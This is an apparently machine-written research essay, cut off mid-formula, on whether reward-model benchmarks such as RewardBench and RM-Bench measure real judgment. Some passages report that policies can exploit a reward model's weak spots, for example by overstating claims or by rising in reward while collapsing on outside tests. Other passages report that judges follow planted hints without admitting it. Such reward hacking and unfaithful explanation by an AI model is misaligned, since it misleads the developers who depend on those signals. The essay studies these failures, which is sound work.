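A reward model that would do equally well on fresh prompts should at least do equally well on the old prompts slightly reworded. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered items from the first RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones, all near the top of the leaderboard. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in some cases below chance.

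A formatting flaw in the maths items made the original scores too high. Every correct answer gave its result in a box, while every wrong answer gave it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. New maths items without this difference in format would probably have produced lower scores too.

Some of the other changes are hostile, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of a faulty one. Users rarely do this, so a large drop is weak evidence about new prompts. Paraphrases are more informative. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way and measured how much accuracy it lost:

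| Section of RewardBench | Accuracy on original items | Points lost to paraphrasing | Points lost on average over all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 | 15.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 | 9.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 | 20.7 |

A language model wrote the paraphrases, and some may have altered the meaning, so the true drop in accuracy from rewording could be a little smaller. It is still large compared with the gaps between leading models. Wu and colleagues reduced the drop by training a second model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. The average drop on Chat fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, but accuracy on the original Chat items also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%.

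*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, on altered items from RM-Bench. It measured confidence, the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the better answer, before and after each change, rather than counting wrong rankings. On the chat items, replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 models. The RewardBench 2 leader's confidence fell under six of the ten changes: irrelevant usernames, irrelevant web links, typos, synonyms and two kinds of translation. The changes affected judgments about maths and code less than those about chat and safety.

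Lower confidence is a warning sign, but it doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, because the margin between two scores can shrink without changing their order. These results therefore can't be converted into points of accuracy.

Generative reward models built on strong chat models may be less sensitive to wording. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), informal wording reversed about 12% of a Llama-based judge's verdicts, but only about 2% of a GPT judge's.

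### One average for six domains

The average score on RewardBench 2 is harder to interpret because the domain scores it combines often don't rise and fall together. Malik and colleagues published domain scores for 18 reward models that they trained with different base models and data. Across these models, Safety and Focus have a correlation of 0.74, while Factuality and Focus have a correlation of −0.46.

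Much of this comes from the training data. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same base model, one on the Tulu dataset and one on a Skywork dataset. The Tulu version scored 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the Skywork version scored 62.9 and 93.7. Their overall averages were only about three points apart, at 63.5 for Tulu and 66.7 for Skywork, but a developer who cares about false statements should clearly prefer the Tulu version.

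Factor analysis is the usual way to check whether one number can summarize many scores. It looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would account for the correlations among the scores. For general benchmarks of language models, a single dimension accounts for 79.4% of the variance in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 75% in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models and ten benchmarks.

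Safety benchmarks are less uniform. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight of them with 134 models and found that one dimension accounted for only 47% of the variance and that three dimensions fit much better. One of the three was how readily a model refuses. Models that refused more readily tended to do well on three benchmarks and badly on a fourth, which penalizes unnecessary refusals. Averaging those four scores would hide the main difference between the models.

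RewardBench 2 looks more like the safety benchmarks, but 18 models from one team are too few to confirm this. Including very weak models in the sample would also raise the correlations, because those models do badly on everything.

The average can still be useful as an index, like a decathlon total, but it shouldn't be read as a measure of a single quality called good judgment. Domain scores avoid this problem, but they are much less precise, with margins of 6 points or more in the three smallest domains. This is a good reason to make those domains larger.

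### Would the ranking stay the same?

Even if scores fall on new items, the order of the models might not change. This happened with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs and the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers had tuned their models to the same test images for years, and many suspected that the scores were inflated. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed intact.

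The drop was smaller for the newer and more accurate models. A drop caused by tuning to the old images should not have shrunk over time, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the new images. Later studies with other image datasets also found large drops and stable rankings. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not claims about how accurate they will be elsewhere.

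Some similar evidence suggests that the broad order of reward models stays fairly stable when the benchmark changes. Scores on RewardBench 2 are about 20 points lower than on the first version, partly because its format is harder. Among 14 ordinary reward models that Malik and colleagues trained (leaving out the three deliberately bad ones), the correlation between scores on the two versions is about 0.90, and between RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench it is about 0.78.

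But Malik and colleagues also found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely on other developers' models than on their own models. They suggested that some of the other developers' models may have been fitted too closely to the first version. Most models on leaderboards come from other developers, so the correlations above may be too high for them.

Rewording can also change rankings. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests ordinary language models, found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six models in 63% of cases. Both figures make the rankings sound less stable than they are. The seven scalar models were all near the top of the same leaderboard, so a small shift could reorder them. With six models, one swap between neighbours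 counts as a new ranking.

The comparison with ImageNet is weaker than it looks for two reasons. ImageNet came with a standard training set, while reward model developers each choose their own training data. Contamination and specialization can therefore inflate some reward models' scores much more than others', which would change the ranking on new items. The gaps between top reward models are also smaller. Only 2 points separate the top two on RewardBench 2, whereas AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition by about 11 percentage points.

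A 10-point lead on RewardBench 2 would probably persist on a new set of items, but a 2-point lead might not. The most direct test would be to rebuild the benchmark from new prompts using the original procedure, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

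## Whether the model prefers answers for the right reasons

The explanation inference assumes that a reward model ranks better answers higher because they are better. If the accurate answers in a benchmark also tend to be tidier, a model that rewards tidiness will score well, but it will later reward false answers when a policy learns to write them tidily. Ranking accuracy does not reveal this construct-irrelevant variance because it measures only which answer the model scored higher.

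### How test makers study thinking

Tests of people have the same problem, since a student can answer a reasoning question by remembering the answer from class. This example comes from *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a set of slides from NAGB, the board that sets policy for national school tests in the United States. Developers who claim that a test measures higher-order thinking have to show that students use such thinking when they take it. The *Standards* made this kind of evidence explicit in the 1999 edition, as Padilla and Benítez (2014) recount in *Validity evidence based on response processes*.

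Test makers often collect evidence of how people reach their answers in cognitive labs, where one person at a time works through the items in front of a researcher. Arieli-Attali, Katz and Cayton-Hodges, in *The Many Faces of Cognitive Labs in Educational Measurement*, describe techniques that elicit and track what test takers are thinking. In a think-aloud protocol, people say what is going through their minds as they work. Response times can also be informative, since someone who correctly answers a question about a long passage after three seconds probably didn't read it. Neither method is conclusive. People can leave out steps or make their reasoning sound more orderly afterwards. Zumbo, Maddox and Care also report that assessment researchers don't agree on what response-process data consist of.

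The written reasoning of a generative reward model is the closest equivalent to a student thinking aloud. Response times don't help with scalar models, which perform the same sequence of calculations however hard the comparison is. But unlike with a student, researchers can change one feature of an answer and repeat the test on a model with no memory of the first attempt, and they can read or alter the model's internal activity.

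### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues give an example of a correct verdict undermined by its stated reason. A user says that a presentation went terribly. Answer A offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, while answer B mentions the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers A, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easy to scan.

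To measure how often this happens, they had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for every pair in three benchmarks. For HelpSteer3, a preference dataset with comments from human raters, Gemini merged the comments into one explanation. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference (the human preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations), Gemini received the answer key and explained why the marked answer was better. Gemini then graded each tested model's reasons on whether they named the factors that decided the comparison in the reference, and it failed vague remarks such as that one answer was "more detailed".

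For $N$ pairs, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model's verdict matches the key on pair $i$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if its reasons pass. The three measures are

$$\text{label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i \qquad \text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(1-v_i)}{\sum_i c_i} \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i v_i$$

Label accuracy is ordinary ranking accuracy. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons are wrong, and fidelity is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right. Fidelity therefore equals label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness).

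RRM-32B, a specialized generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model, are nearly equal on label accuracy but far apart on the other two measures (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Model | Label accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| HelpSteer3 | Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | RRM-32B | 88.5 | 36.7 | 56.0 |
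| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | Qwen3-14B | 87.9 | 20.1 | 70.2 |
| PPE-Preference | RRM-32B | 65.1 | 62.4 | 24.5 |
| PPE-Preference | Qwen3-14B | 65.2 | 36.9 | 41.1 |

Lai and colleagues then used each reward model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. An answer earned +1 if that model preferred it to a fixed reference answer, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. On outside tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

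They also tried to improve the reasons directly. Starting from Qwen3-14B, they trained one reward model to get verdicts right and another to get both verdicts and reasons right. On HelpSteer3, training on verdicts alone raised label accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. On the outside tests, the policy trained with the verdict-only model averaged 59.4, compared with 61.7 for the policy trained with the model that learned both. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the averages were 57.6 for verdicts alone and 59.7 for both.

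Across the reward models used for RLHF, the correlation with the resulting policies' average scores was 0.366 for label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.947 for fidelity. The gap was similar on the other two benchmarks.

### Seven models and one grader

Lai and colleagues don't state how many reward models these correlations cover, but their published scores are consistent with seven, RRM-32B and six built on Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B. With seven models, the 95% confidence intervals are about −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy and about 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity, so they overlap. The six Qwen models are also closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

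Most of the contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are about 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity still does better on all three benchmarks, but the claim that accuracy hardly predicts RLHF results depends on one model.

The comparison between the two training methods is better evidence, because the two reward models in each comparison started from the same base model and used the same training pairs. But it doesn't quite isolate the effect of good reasons. The reference reasons came from Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, so they may have given the reward models information about the answers that the labels alone didn't.

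Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested, but it also wrote the reference reasons and graded every model's reasons. On PPE-Preference, it agreed with the human label on only 62.7% of pairs, less than most of the other models, yet only 1.6% of its correct verdicts had failing reasons. It probably graded reasons more favorably when they resembled its own. Self-preference can't fully explain the low rates, though, because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had them when they reasoned before answering (6.9% and 8.7% on PPE-Preference).

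Lai and colleagues compared the grader's judgments with people's on 53 HelpSteer3 explanations, all written by Qwen3-14B, and got an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. A grader that passed every explanation would score about 0.75 if 60% of them deserved to pass, so the agreement is good but less impressive than 0.90 suggests. The comparison also didn't test whether the reference reasons were correct. On RewardBench 2, Gemini was told to defend the marked answer, not to decide which answer was best, so when the marked answer is wrong, the reference reasons support a wrong answer.

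Even a fair grader would be judging the model's written explanation, which may differ from what caused its verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which language model judges followed hints planted in an answer's metadata and never acknowledged them. A reward model could likewise write about accuracy while its choice depends on length. Fidelity is therefore best understood as measuring whether a model can explain the right choice. Researchers have to change the answers to find out what causes the choice.

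### Separating style from substance

RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), was an early benchmark built on controlled changes. One example has three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the first, which correctly says the cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

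The full benchmark has 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each has a correct and an incorrect answer, and GPT-4o rewrote both in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. These are the results of one 2024 reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the general knowledge prompts, as the percentage of comparisons in which the correct answer won:

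| Style of the correct answer | Against a short wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a formatted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 83.6 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Detailed | 99.5 | 66.1 | 49.7 |
| Formatted | 100.0 | 80.3 | 66.7 |

When the model compared a short correct answer with a formatted wrong one, it chose the wrong one almost every time. Liu, Yao and colleagues average the cells into three scores. Easy accuracy covers comparisons where the correct answer has the fancier style (93% here), normal accuracy those where the styles match (72%), and hard accuracy those where the wrong answer has the fancier style (19%). The best model overall in 2024 scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% across all subjects, so style alone could push its hard accuracy below chance.

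Scores have risen a lot since then. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI tested eight earlier open reward models, which averaged between 64.7% and 75.4% on RM-Bench. Their own 8-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen3, averaged 82.6%, and they list 83.9% for RM-R1, a generative reward model. These averages combine the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better resistance to style.

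A reward model can have high hard accuracy and still be biased by style. In the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy in the top 20, at 69.4%, but its easy accuracy was only 57.5%. It apparently preferred plain answers, which are correct in the hard comparisons but wrong in the easy ones. The difference between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of style bias, and here it shows a bias in the opposite direction from most models'. The item audit also flagged nearly a third of the hard comparisons on general knowledge prompts, so some apparent failures there may be reasonable preferences for a fuller answer.

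*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) concludes that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real quality, citing research showing that scores rise with length when the added words are informative. RM-Bench varies only some aspects of style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works with five style biases, including a preference for many paragraphs.

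Chen and colleagues trained predictors that use only surface features, such as length and punctuation, to guess which of two answers a benchmark marks as better. The predictors were right 62.4% of the time on RewardBench 2 and 54.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 50% for random guessing. These results give a rough idea of how much style could contribute to benchmark scores, but actual reward models may not gain that much from it, because the predictors learned from labelled pairs in the same benchmark. On the first RewardBench, whose designers had tried to stop long answers from winning, the answer marked as better was longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter one would score nearly 60%.

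### What edits reveal about the leading model

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used controlled edits to test five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2.

One test of length bias compared a wrong answer to a school maths question with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model from 2023 chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, chose it less often. They had overcorrected, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

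All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, the models preferred the one stated without doubt, although the doubtful one is less misleading. In a related test, each answer came with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. The leader did best of the five, with a correlation of 0.35 between the confidence level it preferred and whether its verdict was right.

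The test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, used only questions that each reward model had answered correctly on its own. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the leader switched to it 30.8% of the time, compared with 23.7% to 63.3% for the other four models. When the user suggested the correct answer, the leader chose it only 89.3% of the time, so even a correct suggestion led it to abandon some correct answers. This result is hard to reconcile with a model that simply prefers correct answers, and a benchmark whose prompts rarely include the user's own guess would miss it.

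Fein and colleagues also found that reward models' scores correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but each reward model had some with absolute values between 0.2 and 0.4. Answers from one chatbot could therefore score slightly higher than equally good answers from another.

### Noticing changes that matter

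Most of these experiments ask whether a judge ignores changes it should ignore. A judge that approved everything would pass. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two things:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{the edit keeps the meaning}) \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{the edit changes the correct verdict})$$

$S$ measures invariance and $R$ measures sensitivity. A judge that approves everything has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit has an $S$ of 0 and an $R$ of 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging $S$ and $R$ would give them the same score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues always report the two together.

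Their judges had to decide whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Some edits widened the claim, such as from one river basin to all basins, and others made it more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three people labelled every edit without knowing its purpose, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority thought had the intended effect. This left 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't. The researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the cut-off themselves, so that every judge had an invariance of at least 0.90.

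Average invariance across seven judges was 0.945, but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
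| Removing a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reordering the sentence | No | 8.4% |
| Changing the register | No | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | No | 2.9% |

The seven judges were general language models, mostly small ones, not trained reward models. The most sensitive, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56% of the changes, and stronger models might detect many more. The 0.90 requirement also lowers sensitivity, because a cut-off that makes verdicts stable also makes them less likely to change when they should. Still, the weak response to removed hedges fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. A policy trained with such a reward model could learn to overstate its claims, since overstating them would raise its reward and the reward model would rarely detect it.

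The study excluded edits that added filler or elaboration because the annotators couldn't agree on whether such edits kept the meaning. Tests of length bias rely on these same edits. Fein and colleagues' maths questions partly avoid the problem because the final answer stays correct however long the explanation is. For an essay or advice, people would need to check that the longer version is no better.

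Almost any edit slightly moves a scalar reward model's score, so this kind of test needs a rule for what counts as a change. RM-Bench uses which response the model ranks higher. Its normal accuracy measures sensitivity to errors, and the difference between its easy and hard accuracy measures how much style affects the rankings. Benchmark papers could report both numbers beside the average without running more evaluations.

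### Looking inside the model

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. *Probing Preference Representations* introduces MRMBench, which uses probes to test whether a reward model's internal summary of an answer contains information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model stays frozen while the probe is trained on labelled answers.

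On the easier version, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline using its underlying language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Little of the accuracy is therefore specific to the reward model. Five reward models also got exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because their classifiers gave nearly every answer the most common label, which would make those scores less informative than they look.

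A probe can show that a model contains information about correctness, but the model may not use that information to calculate the reward. In a more practical test from the same paper, the developers discarded training examples whose internal summaries were far from all the typical patterns for the six qualities. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting point, compared with 57.3% after ordinary PPO and 54.3% after discarding the same number of examples at random. Distance from these patterns seems to be a useful warning that a reward is unreliable, though it doesn't identify the reason.

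Removing information from the model gives stronger evidence about what it uses. Fein and colleagues found a direction for wordiness by subtracting the average internal activity for concise correct answers from the average for wordy ones. If $p$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activity just before the final score, the corrected activity is

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the length biases in the maths test, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, so that direction evidently contributed little to the five models' benchmark scores. But other links between reward and length remained. For the leading model, the correlation between the two on RewardBench 2 rose from 0.27 to 0.31 because the correction had removed a penalty on long answers.

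The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Biases can also overlap. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which the internal patterns for exploiting length and for exploiting sycophancy were nearly the same, and a detector trained on one worked on the other. This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a given preference depends on length or sycophancy.

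*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that researchers can easily misread a model's internals. In a scalar reward model, the final score is a weighted sum, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each internal component adds to it. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effects of patching, or replacing a component's activity on the better answer with its activity on the worse one and measuring the change in reward. If contributions revealed causes, the two measures would rank the components similarly, but their average rank correlation was −0.26 in an older Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM.

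On one pair of answers, the last layer of the Skywork model contributed most to the score, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first layer had the largest effect. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the model can make up for a late component, while all later components depend on the early ones. With only three pairs per model, the exact correlations mean little, but the results do show that a large contribution doesn't prove a cause. A large patching effect doesn't reveal why the model preferred an answer either, since the first layer processes every word of every answer.

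Nadaf also looked for internal directions that represent concepts, and added each one to the Skywork model's activations to see how the reward changed. The direction for agreement raised the reward the most, even though the same model strongly penalized sycophantic answers in two direct comparisons. The directions for confidence and hedging raised it by nearly equal amounts, although the two concepts are close to opposites. The directions probably share something besides the concepts they are named after. Until interpretability researchers can explain these results, editing the text of an answer is a more reliable way to find out what a reward model responds to.

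## Whether the score predicts results in use

The extrapolation inference depends on the assumption that a reward model which ranks ready-made answers well will also choose good answers from a working policy, or train a better policy. A developer who treats a score of 84.1 as a forecast relies on this assumption most. Researchers can test it directly by using many reward models in these ways and comparing the results with their benchmark scores.

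### How a criterion study works

Such a test is called a criterion study, and it has four steps:

1. Collect a set of reward models and record each one's benchmark score.
2. Give every reward model the same job, such as choosing among the same answers or training copies of the same policy.
3. Measure how each job turned out, for example by the share of maths problems that the chosen answers get right. This outcome is the criterion.
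4. Calculate the correlation between the benchmark scores and the outcomes.

The usual measure is Pearson's correlation. If reward model $i$ has the benchmark score $x_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation between benchmark scores and results in use is 1 if the reward models, plotted as one point each, lie on a rising straight line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

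Best-of-N studies take fairly little compute, because the policy generates its answers once and every reward model scores the same ones. RLHF studies need a separate training run for each reward model, so they tend to be small.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small chat model from Ai2, as the policy to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests. Two of the tests cover maths, and the others cover code, following exact instructions, factual recall, reasoning and general chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for every prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of their selected answers across the seven tests.

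The Factuality domain was the best predictor of the average, and the Math domain predicted results in maths and code especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests requires those skills. The tests also don't measure whether an answer is safe, so the 0.87 is not evidence that a high-scoring reward model picks safe answers.

The standard way to put a margin of error on a correlation is Fisher's transformation. It converts $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models $n$:

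$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.87$ and $n = 113$, $z$ is 1.33 and the margin is 0.19. Converting the ends back to correlations gives an interval from about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models from a few base models and two datasets, and models that share a base model or dataset aren't fully independent data points.

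A correlation of 0.87 is high, but it isn't enough to reliably predict which of two reward models with similar scores will give better results. Suppose that benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across reward models, and that the outcomes scatter evenly around a straight line. A reward model with a 10-point lead over another would then have about an 89% chance of giving better best-of-16 results. With a 2-point lead, which is what the top model has over the runner-up, the chance would be about 60%.

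The policy was also convenient for the study. Malik and colleagues tried three stronger chat models, but more of those models' 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had less to choose between. Developers in 2026 work with far stronger policies than these. The 0.87 may still hold for those policies on harder tasks, but this study didn't test that.

### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues also trained the same policy with PPO, using 17 of their own reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. Before training, the policy scored 54.1. A version trained by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, scored 60.3.

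| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy and its prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

Among the nine matched reward models, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to the policy. The deliberately bad reward models did worse, so developers can use the benchmark to avoid a broken reward model.

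The results for the mismatched reward models are more troubling. The one with the highest benchmark score of all 17 also had the highest best-of-16 results, yet PPO with it left the policy at 54.5, barely above the starting point. This reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the policy from Tulu, which share a base model and differ only in their later training. The two reward models trained only on Skywork's data came from the same lineage as the policy, but their training prompts differed from the ones used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap for the mismatched models. Other benchmarks would have been just as misleading, and the three Llama-based models had the three highest scores on the first RewardBench.

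The finding about ancestry depends on only three reward models with one base model. Malik and colleagues tested only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy, so they could not include more distant families. They also reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs, which helps a reward model whose policy improves early and then gets worse. A developer who stops training at a fixed point might see larger differences among the nine.

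They advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train a new one that suits their own policy, instead of using the top model itself. This is sensible, but the top model's published benchmark score would not apply to the new model, which would have its own score.

### Range restriction

The correlation in a study like this depends heavily on which reward models it includes. The published scores for the 17 models give the following values:

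| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| All but the three deliberately bad ones | 14 | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| Only the nine matched ones | 9 | 0.72 | −0.25 |

The correlation of 0.72 for PPO is almost entirely due to one reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and lowered the policy's result to 38.0. Without it, the correlation is about 0.21. Removing the other two bad models as well makes the correlation strongly negative, because the five mismatched models then stand out as high scorers with poor results. For the nine matched models alone, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so the study can't show whether the benchmark helps in choosing among them.

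The drop from 0.92 to 0.66 for best-of-16 is an example of range restriction, which Zhu describes as familiar to testers since the work of the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen. If everyone in a group has a similar score, the scatter around the line stays the same but there is less of a trend to see. If a correlation is $r$ in a wide group, and a narrower group has only a share $u$ of its standard deviation, the correlation in the narrower group will be about

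$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

A correlation of $r = 0.87$ would fall to 0.40 in a group with a quarter of the spread in scores. Employers have the same problem when they check a hiring test against job performance, because they only have performance records for the people they hired.

Testers often use the formula in reverse, to estimate what the correlation would be in the full group. That would be a mistake for a developer who has already ruled out the bad reward models, because the lower correlation describes the group the developer is choosing from.

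### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) was the first large study to compare reward model benchmarks with people's opinions of the trained policies. It introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The second has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, on subjects such as maths, science and code, with 32 sampled answers to each prompt.

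For the criterion study, Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models that had scored high on the first RewardBench. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they built a set of preference pairs from these answers, with the model's top-scoring answer as the chosen one and another answer as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of Llama with DPO on each set and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. The nine copies and three unaltered Llama models received 12,190 votes in total.

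Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of the resulting ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Other measures did much worse. One PPE measure uses a reward model to rank 20 chatbots and checks how well that ranking agrees with the one from human votes. This agreement had almost no correlation with the results of training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares reward models with the automatic metrics used in machine translation, describes the same distinction in translation, where a metric can be good at judging single translations (the segment level) or at ranking whole translation systems (the system level). Training uses judgments of single answers, so it makes sense that segment-level measures predict its results better.

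Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. If so, the leading model's 66.3 on precise instructions might be more informative than its average of 84.1.

With nine reward models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the benchmark could predict almost perfectly or be barely useful. The 0.77 is also probably too high, because it comes from the best of many measures. With nine models, an unrelated measure has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.67, so a search through dozens of measures would probably find at least one that high by chance. The result for checkable answers is even more fragile. Average accuracy on them has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena ratings, which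 falls to about 0.33 when the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B, is removed.

The policies' ratings ranged only from 1172 to 1216, so the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. Llama's rating was 1178 before training, and training with four of the nine reward models did not raise it.

Frick and colleagues report a negative correlation between scores on the first RewardBench and these ratings. The range of scores was again narrow, because they had picked the reward models from the top of RewardBench. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences at the top of that leaderboard, but it doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good reward models from bad ones.

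The results also complicate the finding about ancestry. One of the better policies was trained using InternLM2-7B-Reward, which belongs to a different model family from Llama, while Llama scored 1176 after training with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. A mismatch between the policy's model family and the reward model's may matter less in DPO, which trains on answers collected in advance, whereas PPO has the reward model score new answers throughout training.

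### An experiment with a known standard

Nobody can look up the true quality of an answer, so in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) built an artificial setting where the standard is known. They trained ten reward models from the same base model on the same data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 pairings.

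For each pairing, they compared a policy optimized with the copy, $\pi$, with one optimized directly with the standard, $\pi^*$. Both started from the same policy $\pi_0$. If $J$ is a policy's average score by the standard, the measure is

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

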